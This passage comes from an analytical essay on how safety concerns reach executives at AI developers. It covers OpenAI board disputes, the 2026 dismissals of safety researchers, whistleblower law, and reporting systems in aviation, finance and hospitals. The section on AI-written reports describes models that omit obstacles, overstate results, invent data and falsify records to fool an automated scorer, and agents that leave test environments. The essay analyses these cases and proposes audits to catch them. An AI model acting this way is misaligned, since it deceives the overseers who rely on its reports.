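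Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. In his October 2025 deposition, he said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that much of the material had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He gave his account under oath, unlike the interviews, but he had been a party to the dispute and much of his knowledge was second-hand.

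One disagreement concerned a test that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, ran in India in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine there without proper safety testing. The two companies had a joint safety board to review new models, but Kokotajlo's view, as given in the NZ Herald's reprint of the article, was that such procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that Microsoft denied the claim at the time. Unclear ownership is an obvious explanation for a case like this. One company ran the product and the other had built the model, so each could think the other was responsible for telling OpenAI's directors.

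Of these details, Altman's reaction to public criticism best fits the theory about leaders who dislike bad news. According to Fortune (2024), he rebuked Toner before his dismissal because she co-wrote an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. An employee who heard about this might well have concluded that criticism was unwelcome. But many chief executives would object to a director criticising the company in print, including some who would welcome the same criticism in a board meeting.

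Fortune (2025) described "The OpenAI Files", in which two nonprofit watchdogs gathered concerns about the company's leaders from legal documents, media coverage and insiders. Such compilations are useful for finding material, but counting the accusations in them can overstate the number of witnesses, because the same former employees and directors tend to be behind the lawsuits, the articles and the insider accounts.

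The complaint was that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the directors too little or told them untrue things. None of the parties alleged that flattery had misled the board. Tech Brew reports that the board has since filled with Altman's allies. Friendly directors might feign agreement even more than the directors Park and colleagues surveyed, but there is no public evidence of what OpenAI's directors say to Altman in private.

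According to Tech Brew, Altman said in the New Yorker article that his instincts are out of step with much of traditional AI safety thinking. He may well have good reasons, and stating his view is more honest than hiding it. But a safety researcher who reads the remark learns more about the boss's opinion and can echo it more easily, which is one small sign of the conditions for opinion conformity.

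### Reports that AI models write

AI models now write some of the reports that people at these companies read. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach couldn't read all the material themselves, so they relied on OpenAI's model Sol for much of the analysis, even though Sol had taken part in the breach. According to Jackson and Ford, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

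When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If a manager asked such a model to check four safety logs and it couldn't open one, it might truthfully report that it found no problems but not mention that it had read only three.

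The research group Epoch AI found something similar in October, when it asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. A research director who read only the write-ups would have thought the projects went better than they did. According to 杨, the New York Times also described OpenAI's systems hiding mistakes and inventing data.

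METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents in the Hugging Face breach spent most of their effort convincing an automated scorer that they had solved the test legitimately, which included trying to falsify the record of what they had done. OpenAI says that these attempts did not affect the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, and that it found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. That is somewhat reassuring, but the agents had learned to satisfy whoever awarded the score, which might be a manager if they were writing a report for one.

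A model that doesn't mention obstacles resembles an employee withholding information, and one that overstates its results resembles an employee softening it. The comparison may be misleading, because employees stay silent deliberately, while researchers can't yet be sure that a model knows what it is leaving out when it doesn't mention a missing file. A more mundane explanation is that the model's trainers rewarded short answers and finished tasks without checking whether it had reported what went wrong.

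Even so, something like Prendergast's theory applies most directly to training. Developers train models partly on ratings, and a rater who doesn't know the right answer will tend to reward the one that looks right. OpenAI found that adding users' ratings to GPT-4o's training signals made the model more agreeable. This is the best-documented case of a person or model inside an AI company learning to please whoever judges its work. But OpenAI showed this only for conversations with users, and neither it nor Epoch AI showed that a tendency to please caused the missing obstacles or the inflated results.

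An experiment could test whether a model leaves obstacles out of its reports to suit the reader. Researchers would give the model the same blocked task many times, telling it in half the runs that the manager hopes the work is finished and in the other half that the manager suspects a problem. If the model left out the obstacle in 10% of runs in both halves, carelessness or brevity would be the likely cause. If it did so in 30% of runs with the hopeful manager and 5% with the suspicious one, it would be fitting its report to the reader.

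Companies can also check an AI model's reports far more easily than those of a team lead or head of safety, because they have a log of what the model did but no comparable record of what a person knew. If a model omits an important obstacle in 10% of its reports, an auditor who compares 50 reports with the logs has a better than 99% chance of catching at least one omission. If the rate is 1%, the chance falls to about 39%, so catching rare omissions requires a much larger sample.

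If the company gives the check to a similar model, that model may overlook the same omissions because it was trained in the same way. Two reporting routes can likewise fail together when everyone on both is afraid of the same subject. The investigators who used Sol had little choice, because they had only six days to get through a million messages. But an executive who reads a weekly AI summary of AI-written test reports has time to read a few of the originals.

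### Companies that publish less

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models left test environments and attacked other systems, according to 杨's summary. Experts it cites still regard OpenAI's record as the worst, for both the number of worrying incidents and the severity of some. Kokotajlo, who has long criticised OpenAI, added that the other companies were not much better.

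Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published any account that shows, date by date, which staff noticed a problem and whom they told. xAI publicly attributed offensive posts by its chatbot Grok in 2025 to changes in the bot's instructions, but did not describe what its staff had noticed beforehand. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether warnings at these companies reach executives.

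The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because almost every date its critics use against it comes from documents it published itself. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o also became widely known because OpenAI wrote about them. The same problem arose with the hospital units, where the better ones reported more errors. Disclosing a problem doesn't excuse it, though. OpenAI might be more open than its rivals and also have worse safeguards, and nobody can separate the two effects until the others publish as much.

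A company deciding whether to publish an account like OpenAI's weighs much the same things as a tester deciding whether to speak up. The benefit is uncertain and mostly goes to others, while the company risks hostile articles and perhaps a subpoena. If journalists and regulators treat an open account more harshly than silence, the next company that discovers a team's observation from May went unread will be tempted to leave it out.

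## Dissent, dismissal and whistleblowing at AI developers

An employee considering reporting a danger can look at how the company treated colleagues who objected before her. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger outside the normal chain of command, inside the company or to outsiders. Few cases are known at AI developers, and most come from OpenAI. In several, the company and the employee disagree about why the employee left, and colleagues who can't find out the truth have to act on their best guess.

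### Shares in exchange for silence

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and threatened in its paperwork to take back shares already earned by anyone who refused. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team that spring, had refused to sign.

Sam Altman replied that he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. An executive may sign legal papers without reading them, so his statement and her report can both be true. OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares.

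The agreement bound people only after they left, so it couldn't stop a tester from telling her boss about a dangerous model. But an executive who knows that staff will keep quiet after they leave has less reason to worry about ignoring them while they still work there.

In the same spring OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) gives Aschenbrenner's account that he sent the board a memo about weak security and that the company reprimanded him for it. Aschenbrenner said the company later dismissed him over a document he had shared with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

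### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to VentureBeat, 11 of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, one worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, and one had left Google DeepMind. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their central claim that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

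In an open letter, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees argued that staff were among the few people who could hold these companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking outside the company, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and releasing a model that deceives its testers might be reckless without being illegal.

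The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

- A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of its risks.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Staff should be free to criticise in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
- A company should not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

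The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides whether the other routes have failed. An employee who is wrong about the danger could publish details that help a rival or a criminal. But if the company made that decision, the principle would not protect anyone the company wanted to silence.

Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). He was describing publishing research, not telling superiors about risks.

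Two years later, OpenAI's staff seemed fairly willing to object. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues mention the Pacing the Frontier petition, which 394 OpenAI employees signed. They also cite Altman's public promise on September 12, 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Both suggest that not everybody at the company was afraid.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

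On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company told reporters that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Journal's report concerned confidential information that had allegedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

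On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique behind the Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them.

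Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said the company told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his statement that "talking to METR was my job" and his account of a meeting with the head of safety, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

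Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access to help with recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident because the two inboxes appeared as one, and that she told the executive within minutes.

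Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' written reasoning readable by monitors. He said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, checked with his managers, and kept board members and senior executives informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI responded on October 9 that it had parted ways with the researchers after "a thorough investigation", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), and accused them of violating clear policies on sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number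 of violations, but did not disclose the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

### Where the two accounts conflict

The researchers don't deny that Korbak was in close contact with METR, that Balesni shared material with people at other companies, or that Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her, but they deny that this broke the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say that the company was writing its policies for the investigation as it went along.

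Both could be partly right. A company can have a clear written rule about confidential information but also a custom of letting researchers talk freely with outside evaluators. An employee could then break the rule by following the custom.

Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, thought the company had disclosed too little. According to 凤凰网, he did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but he thought the type of information was crucial in judging whether such a drastic step was justified. Employers often have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, so OpenAI's silence on the details isn't evidence that it has none. But outsiders have three detailed accounts from one side and only a general accusation from the other, and the detail alone doesn't make those accounts true.

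The text of the information policy on the day each person acted would help to settle the matter, as would messages showing whether managers had approved the contacts. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. If a dozen people shared similar material with METR and the company dismissed only the one who had also criticised it, the policy would look like a pretext. If it dismissed everyone who shared such material, the researchers' explanation would be much weaker.

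Even by the researchers' account, the disputed conduct was mostly communication with outsiders, and Balesni had direct access to board members. None of the three says they lost their job for telling a superior about a danger, and neither side mentions flattery. Their case is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI's staff may tell outside evaluators than of whether bad news reaches Altman.

### How a dismissal can silence people who misunderstand it

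More broadly, the researchers claim that the way OpenAI dismissed them has made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang warned those who remained that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because in Morrison and Milliken's theory employees learn the risk of speaking up from gossip and tend to exaggerate it. It doesn't take much exaggeration. For the invented tester who weighed a delayed launch against a setback to her career, with the same values as before, the expected benefit of reporting covers the expected cost and the effort only while she thinks the chance of that setback is below 7.5%:

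20% × 100 = 7.5% × 200 + 5

If she put the chance at 3% in September and at 10% after seeing a guard escort a colleague out, she would now keep quiet. Even if she doesn't believe that OpenAI punished Korbak for raising concerns, she can't tell what he did wrong and so can't be sure that she isn't doing it too.

The letter therefore asks OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could do that without conceding anything about the dismissals. A tester who knew that the rule concerned material sent to outsiders would also know that she could safely send a report to her own team lead.

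There is little evidence yet of the effect's size. The three people making the claim no longer work at OpenAI, so they depend on what former colleagues tell them, and they have a reason to present their dismissals as a threat to everybody. OpenAI has an equally obvious reason to deny the claim. Comparing the number of internal reports before and after October wouldn't measure the effect without a separate count of the problems staff noticed.

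### Robinson, Coxon and the complaint about haste

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the same week, after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his October 3 essay in The Atlantic, which argued that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, so his view that the fault lay in the culture rather than a missing rule deserves some weight. Bot Mutiny adds that TechCrunch, which covered both stories, reported no connection between his resignation and the three dismissals.

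Robinson wanted developers to work more like the operators of nuclear plants. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, also emphasizes how the company works rather than anyone's fear of speaking up.

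His complaint is evidence against explaining early releases by flattery alone. If haste is the problem, an executive who hates compliments would still release models too early, because the tests would be thin and nobody would have time to think about the results. Twelve launches in three and a half years is one every three and a half months on average. At that rate, a tester who finds a problem three weeks before each release would be working against a deadline three or four times a year.

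Haste and fear should affect a company's internal reports differently. Under haste, reports on every subject would be late and short, including those on subjects the chief executive doesn't care about. Under fear or flattery, reports on routine subjects would be fine, and the gaps would cluster around the chief executive's favourite projects. Someone with access to a year of internal reports could check this, though the chief executive's favourite project often has the tightest deadline too, which would make the causes hard to separate.

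Robinson assembled the final safety reports, so he was well placed to see haste but less able to see what testers never wrote down. Staff who agree too readily that a schedule is reasonable may also help keep it tight. That would be opinion conformity, but Robinson didn't allege it.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he had warned that AI could cause human extinction and had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. His dispute with the companies seems to be about how they handle this risk, since their leaders already know about it and discuss it in public. Staff may still keep other information from them.

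Some readers distrust people who speak out after leaving. 凤凰网 collected comments on Robinson's essay, including a proposal that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The commenters meant it as a jibe, but wealth does bias the record. People who have sold enough shares to live on can afford to speak, so the public hears more from rich leavers than from junior testers with rent to pay. A resignation also leaves the company with one fewer person who might have objected to the next release.

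### The survey in which 82% had kept quiet

Later that month, Mousicos (2026) reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting, the gradual process by which employees earn their shares.

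The 82% figure is weak evidence about frontier developers. The agency published it on its own blog, and anyone relying on it would need to know how many people answered and how the agency found them. "AI workers" could mean a red team at Anthropic or the staff of a firm that adds a chatbot to its shopping site. The question also covers both dangerous abilities and inaccurate product claims, so a worker who once did not object to an exaggerated sales presentation counts the same as one who hid a serious test result.

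Even if the sample were perfect, the number would be less alarming than it sounds, because Milliken and colleagues found a comparable share of 85% among the employees they interviewed in ordinary jobs. The two questions differ, but the comparison doesn't suggest that people who build AI are unusually silent.

A question about whether something has ever happened also gives high numbers for rare behaviour. Suppose each worker has had ten concerns and keeps quiet about any one of them with a probability of 16%:

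- The chance of having kept quiet at least once is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%.
- The chance of having done so more than once is about 49%.

These figures are for people who speak up about five times in six, and they are close to the survey's 82% and 54%. Other assumptions would also fit the survey's two numbers, including that a large minority never speaks up. To find out which is true of its own staff, a company would need to ask employees about their most recent concern and whether they raised it.

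The fear about equity is plausible, however, and the 2024 reform addressed only part of it. OpenAI promised not to take back shares that people had already earned. An employee dismissed one year into a four-year grant worth $2 million would usually keep $500,000 and lose the $1.5 million that hadn't vested. The employee would lose that money even without an exit agreement, and a threat of dismissal is enough to make them think about the loss.

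AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, has a more careful survey. It developed the questions with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved them. AIWI does not compare or rank companies, so respondents do not help their employer by flattering it. It plans to use the results for its own strategy and for research on how staff experience and report risk, so outsiders may never get a score for each company.

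### What the law protects

California has the most specific law for frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The European Union extended its general whistleblower directive of 2019 to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. At the federal level in the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which is still a proposal.

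| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws | Breaches of federal law on AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
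| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | The company's own channel or a public authority; the public only under set conditions | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a superior |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, with court orders and legal fees | The employer must justify the dismissal; compensation | A complaint to the Labor Department, then court; reinstatement and double back pay |

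California sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also occur in one of several listed ways, such as through a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

The hypothetical tester whose model edited a check and lied about it would probably count as a covered employee, since her job is to assess such risks. But she would need reasonable cause to believe that the finding revealed a specific and substantial danger, and her point was that nobody knew whether the model behaved this way outside tests. Testers mostly find ambiguous warning signs like hers, so the law is less useful to them than to an employee who is confident of a catastrophe.

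Korbak's case shows another gap. A private evaluation group such as METR isn't on California's list of recipients and wouldn't be a public authority under the EU directive or the proposed federal act. The provisions in the table therefore don't protect an employee who tells METR about a danger, although they might protect one who tells a manager or the attorney general the same thing. Balesni's discussions with board members come closer to what the California act covers, but only if they concerned a danger or breach that the act describes.

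Under the act, an employee who qualifies has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. A company would likely cite a breach of its information policy, so a court would ask the same questions about the policy and about how the company treated others.

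The act also requires large developers, defined as those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Both intervals are too long for a release three weeks away. The EU directive allows a company up to three months to give feedback.

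The directive would do little for a researcher in San Francisco, who would have no obvious European court in which to claim its protection. It doesn't cover Google DeepMind's London staff either, since Britain has left the EU. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and reveals a danger to anyone's health or safety. The act has no threshold of 50 victims, so on this point a tester in London has a better claim than one in California.

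### What companies promise their staff

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements. The policy gives staff several ways to raise a concern, including a hotline, and forbids retaliation against people who use them in good faith. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

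In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers in its AI Safety Index. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and had done so after the press exposed its exit agreements. Publication is the first thing assessors can check, because they can't compare a policy with the practice of safer industries until they have read it. Publishing a policy also earns a company credit for the text alone.

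OpenAI, the company with the published policy, also dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute about its rules. OpenAI says that they broke a different policy, so the dismissals don't show that the published one failed. Korbak's job required him to talk to outside investigators, and a speak-up policy written for an employee with a complaint about her manager gives someone in his position little help. An assessor could also ask each developer for its written rule on what staff may tell outside evaluators the company has invited, and who has to approve it.

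## Reporting channels that bypass the chain of command

AI companies' speak-up policies are too new to judge by their results. Aviation, listed companies and hospitals have had reporting channels that bypass managers for much longer, and researchers have studied what some of them achieved.

### Aviation: telling NASA and not the regulator

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling TWA's pilots.

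The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 under which pilots would admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage trust in the programme, so it asked NASA to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists its four principles as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

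According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing and destroys the original. If the report describes a hazard, the analysts send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. They also publish many reports in a public database and a newsletter. After one alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it.

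The immunity covers only penalties, so the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule. It imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot has had no other violation in five years, and the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. Crimes, accidents and incompetence don't qualify.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. Its analysts have issued over 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, about one for every 280, but NASA has no power to correct a hazard itself.

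### Why nobody can count the crashes that didn't happen

There is good evidence that people report more when they are protected. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) records half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. In 2001 the Danish parliament made reports confidential and barred prosecutors from using them against the reporter. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003) records that reports of operational incidents then rose by more than 75%.

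The Danish law also made it illegal not to report, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of protection alone. Some of it may also have been a recovery from the drop between 1996 and 1998. If reports had stayed at their 1998 level until the law took effect, a 75% rise would have brought them to only 88% of the 1996 figure.

The Netherlands had a similar experience after a Delta crew at Amsterdam abandoned a take-off in 1998 because another aircraft was crossing the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reported in FlightGlobal that controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports.

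It is much harder to show that the extra reports prevented accidents. NASA calls the number of accidents its system has prevented "unknowable". The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) examined a law that extended protected reporting across the EU from November 2015. Yearly reports rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, and the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights. The Commission thought the law had probably helped but drew "no firm conclusions", partly because other safety measures were taking effect at the same time. The accident rate had been falling since 2014, before the law applied.

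Accidents are so rare that a single country can learn little from its own record. A country with 550,000 flights a year would expect about 1.9 accidents a year at the old European rate and about 0.7 at the new one. It would have no accidents in about one year in seven at the old rate and one year in two at the new rate, so one accident-free year would be weak evidence that its rate had fallen.

Counting minor incidents avoids this problem but creates another, because the count depends on people reporting them. After a Danish campaign in autumn 2002 against aircraft straying onto runways, reported cases in private flying rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9. Christensen reads this as gradual improvement. The campaign probably prompted pilots to report more at first, and some of the later fall may be due to pilots losing interest in reporting, although a drop from 52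 to 9 seems too large for that alone to explain. Similarly, hospital units that report more errors may be making more of them or may just be more willing to report them.

### Hotlines that reach the board

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of an American listed company, the directors who oversee its accounts, to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to complain about accounting. Many companies pay an outside firm to run the hotline and web form. Compliance staff usually investigate the complaints, and the serious ones go to the committee.

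*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses one provider's records of nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, companies whose staff used the system more had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch explain this pattern by arguing that more reports indicate managers who want to deal with problems early.

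This may be right, but the study shows only an association. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Most of the reports concerned matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, where an investigator can often establish what happened. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of whether a company is safe.

Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment* cites a finding that companies used their hotlines less if they were growing rapidly or had weak governance or internal controls. Every leading AI developer is growing rapidly, so hotlines might get the fewest reports at the companies that most need them. Executives can mistake a lack of reports for a good sign. In an article published by the hotline vendor NAVEX Global (2018), Stubben and Welch wrote that many leadership teams had set a goal of zero reports.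 A company can easily meet that goal by not telling its employees about the hotline.

An anonymous hotline makes employees less likely to withhold safety concerns. It can also prevent those concerns from being softened on their way to the board, but only if directors see the caller's own words. If directors instead receive a quarterly table that lists 40 complaints by category, they are still relying on a summary, written by compliance staff rather than the head of safety.

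### Paying people to tell the regulator

In 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began paying for tips. Anyone whose information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. A tipster who goes through a lawyer can stay anonymous.

The Dodd-Frank whistleblower provision applied to nearly all listed companies at almost the same time, so researchers had no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, found one using older state laws, under which a state could reward someone who exposed accounting fraud at a company its pension fund had invested in. Companies that these funds had invested in already faced the threat of paid whistleblowers, which was new to other companies in 2011.

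After 2011 the newly exposed companies' fraud risk fell further than that of the companies already covered. Radical Compliance's *Study* puts the reduction at 12% to 22% in relative terms, so a 5% risk would become about 4%. According to Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work*, the researchers did not count proven frauds but used F-scores, which estimate the risk of fraud from a company's accounts. Lee had also found, in her dissertation, that the state laws cut the probability of accounting fraud by 7%, and Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, found significantly less financial reporting fraud after the SEC programme began.

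Berger and Lee think the threat of a tip works because managers tighten controls and correct a fraud before anyone can report it.

Most people who send tips to the SEC receive no award. *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the SEC received over 4,200 tips in 2016 but had paid only 34 people since its whistleblower programme began. Those 34 shared more than $111 million, an average of over $3 million each. Total awards have since passed $2.2 billion, according to the National Law Review. These totals don't show how employers treated the thousands of people whose tips led to no penalty. For them, the chance to stay anonymous may matter more than the chance of an award.

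### Hospital guardians

In 2015 the lawyer Sir Robert Francis reported that England's National Health Service (NHS) did not always support workers who spoke up, and that patients had suffered as a result. NHS organisations then appointed Freedom to Speak Up guardians, so that workers could take any concern to someone outside their line of management. The National Guardian's Office, which trained and led the guardians, counted over 1,200 of them.

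A guardian is a person the worker can talk to, unlike a form or a phone line. A nurse who feels something is wrong on her ward but can't name a broken rule can talk it over first. This suits the employees Detert and Edmondson described, who stay silent because speaking up seems out of place, and it could also help those who think they need solid data before saying anything.

There is much less evidence on the effects of guardians than on the effects of rewards for reporting fraud. The office's last reviews, which focused on temporary workers and staff trained overseas, found that many staff felt increasingly confident about speaking up but some groups still faced barriers. Guardians were introduced throughout England as part of a wider effort to change the culture, so it is hard to know how much of the increase in confidence is due to them, and confidence is only a step towards safer care.

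The government closed the national office at the end of June 2026, after Penny Dash's review of patient safety recommended giving the office's work to others. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026) says that NHS England would take on some of this work and that hospitals would have more responsibility for the rest. Hospitals must still have a guardian in 2026/27, and the care regulator is to check their arrangements. The Health Service Journal (2026) reported that experts warned of a "chilling effect" on staff who might speak up.

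It is too early to know whether the experts are right. The same worry led the FAA to hand its programme to NASA. NHS England is one of the health service's national managers, so a nurse may hesitate to trust a channel that it supports. Gowpen's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026) reports another weakness, which is that many surveyed guardians did not get the emotional support that the rules recommend.

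### The tester's finding in each channel

The invented tester's finding about deception is ambiguous, and nobody in her company has broken a law.

| Channel | Would it accept her finding? | Who would have to judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| A system like NASA's | Yes, because it takes hazards as well as mistakes | Outside analysts, who would need to understand AI testing |
| A hotline to the board | Probably, though it expects theft, harassment and false accounts | Compliance staff, then directors |
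| Paid tips to a regulator | Only if the company had also broken a law, for instance by misleading investors | The regulator's lawyers and accountants |
| A guardian | Yes, because it takes any concern | Whoever the guardian passes it to |

Paid tips are the worst fit for her case. Even under a new law on AI, the reward would come out of a penalty, and a warning that prevents the harm may leave nothing to penalise. A fixed payment for useful warnings would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to decide which warnings were useful, and that person's opinion would influence what testers report.

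NASA's immunity wouldn't help her much either, because it protects pilots from a regulator's penalties for their own mistakes. She has made no mistake, and she is afraid of her employer rather than a regulator. The immunity would be more useful to the on-call staff at OpenAI who advised in June 2026 that a hacking test need not stop. An engineer who later realised the advice was a mistake could say so without risking a penalty, and other companies could learn from it, as TWA might have learned from United.

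Anonymity protects people less at an AI developer than in aviation. NASA received 8,846 aviation safety reports in February 2026, 266 of them from air traffic controllers, so a report without a name could have come from any of many people. If an employee reports the result of a deception test that only three people ran, her manager has a one in three chance of guessing who reported it, and the company's logs may show who opened the transcripts that week. A reporting system shared by all the developers would hide her better, especially if it published lessons months later and changed the details. But an alert about a dangerous model due for release in three weeks can't wait months or leave out which model it is.

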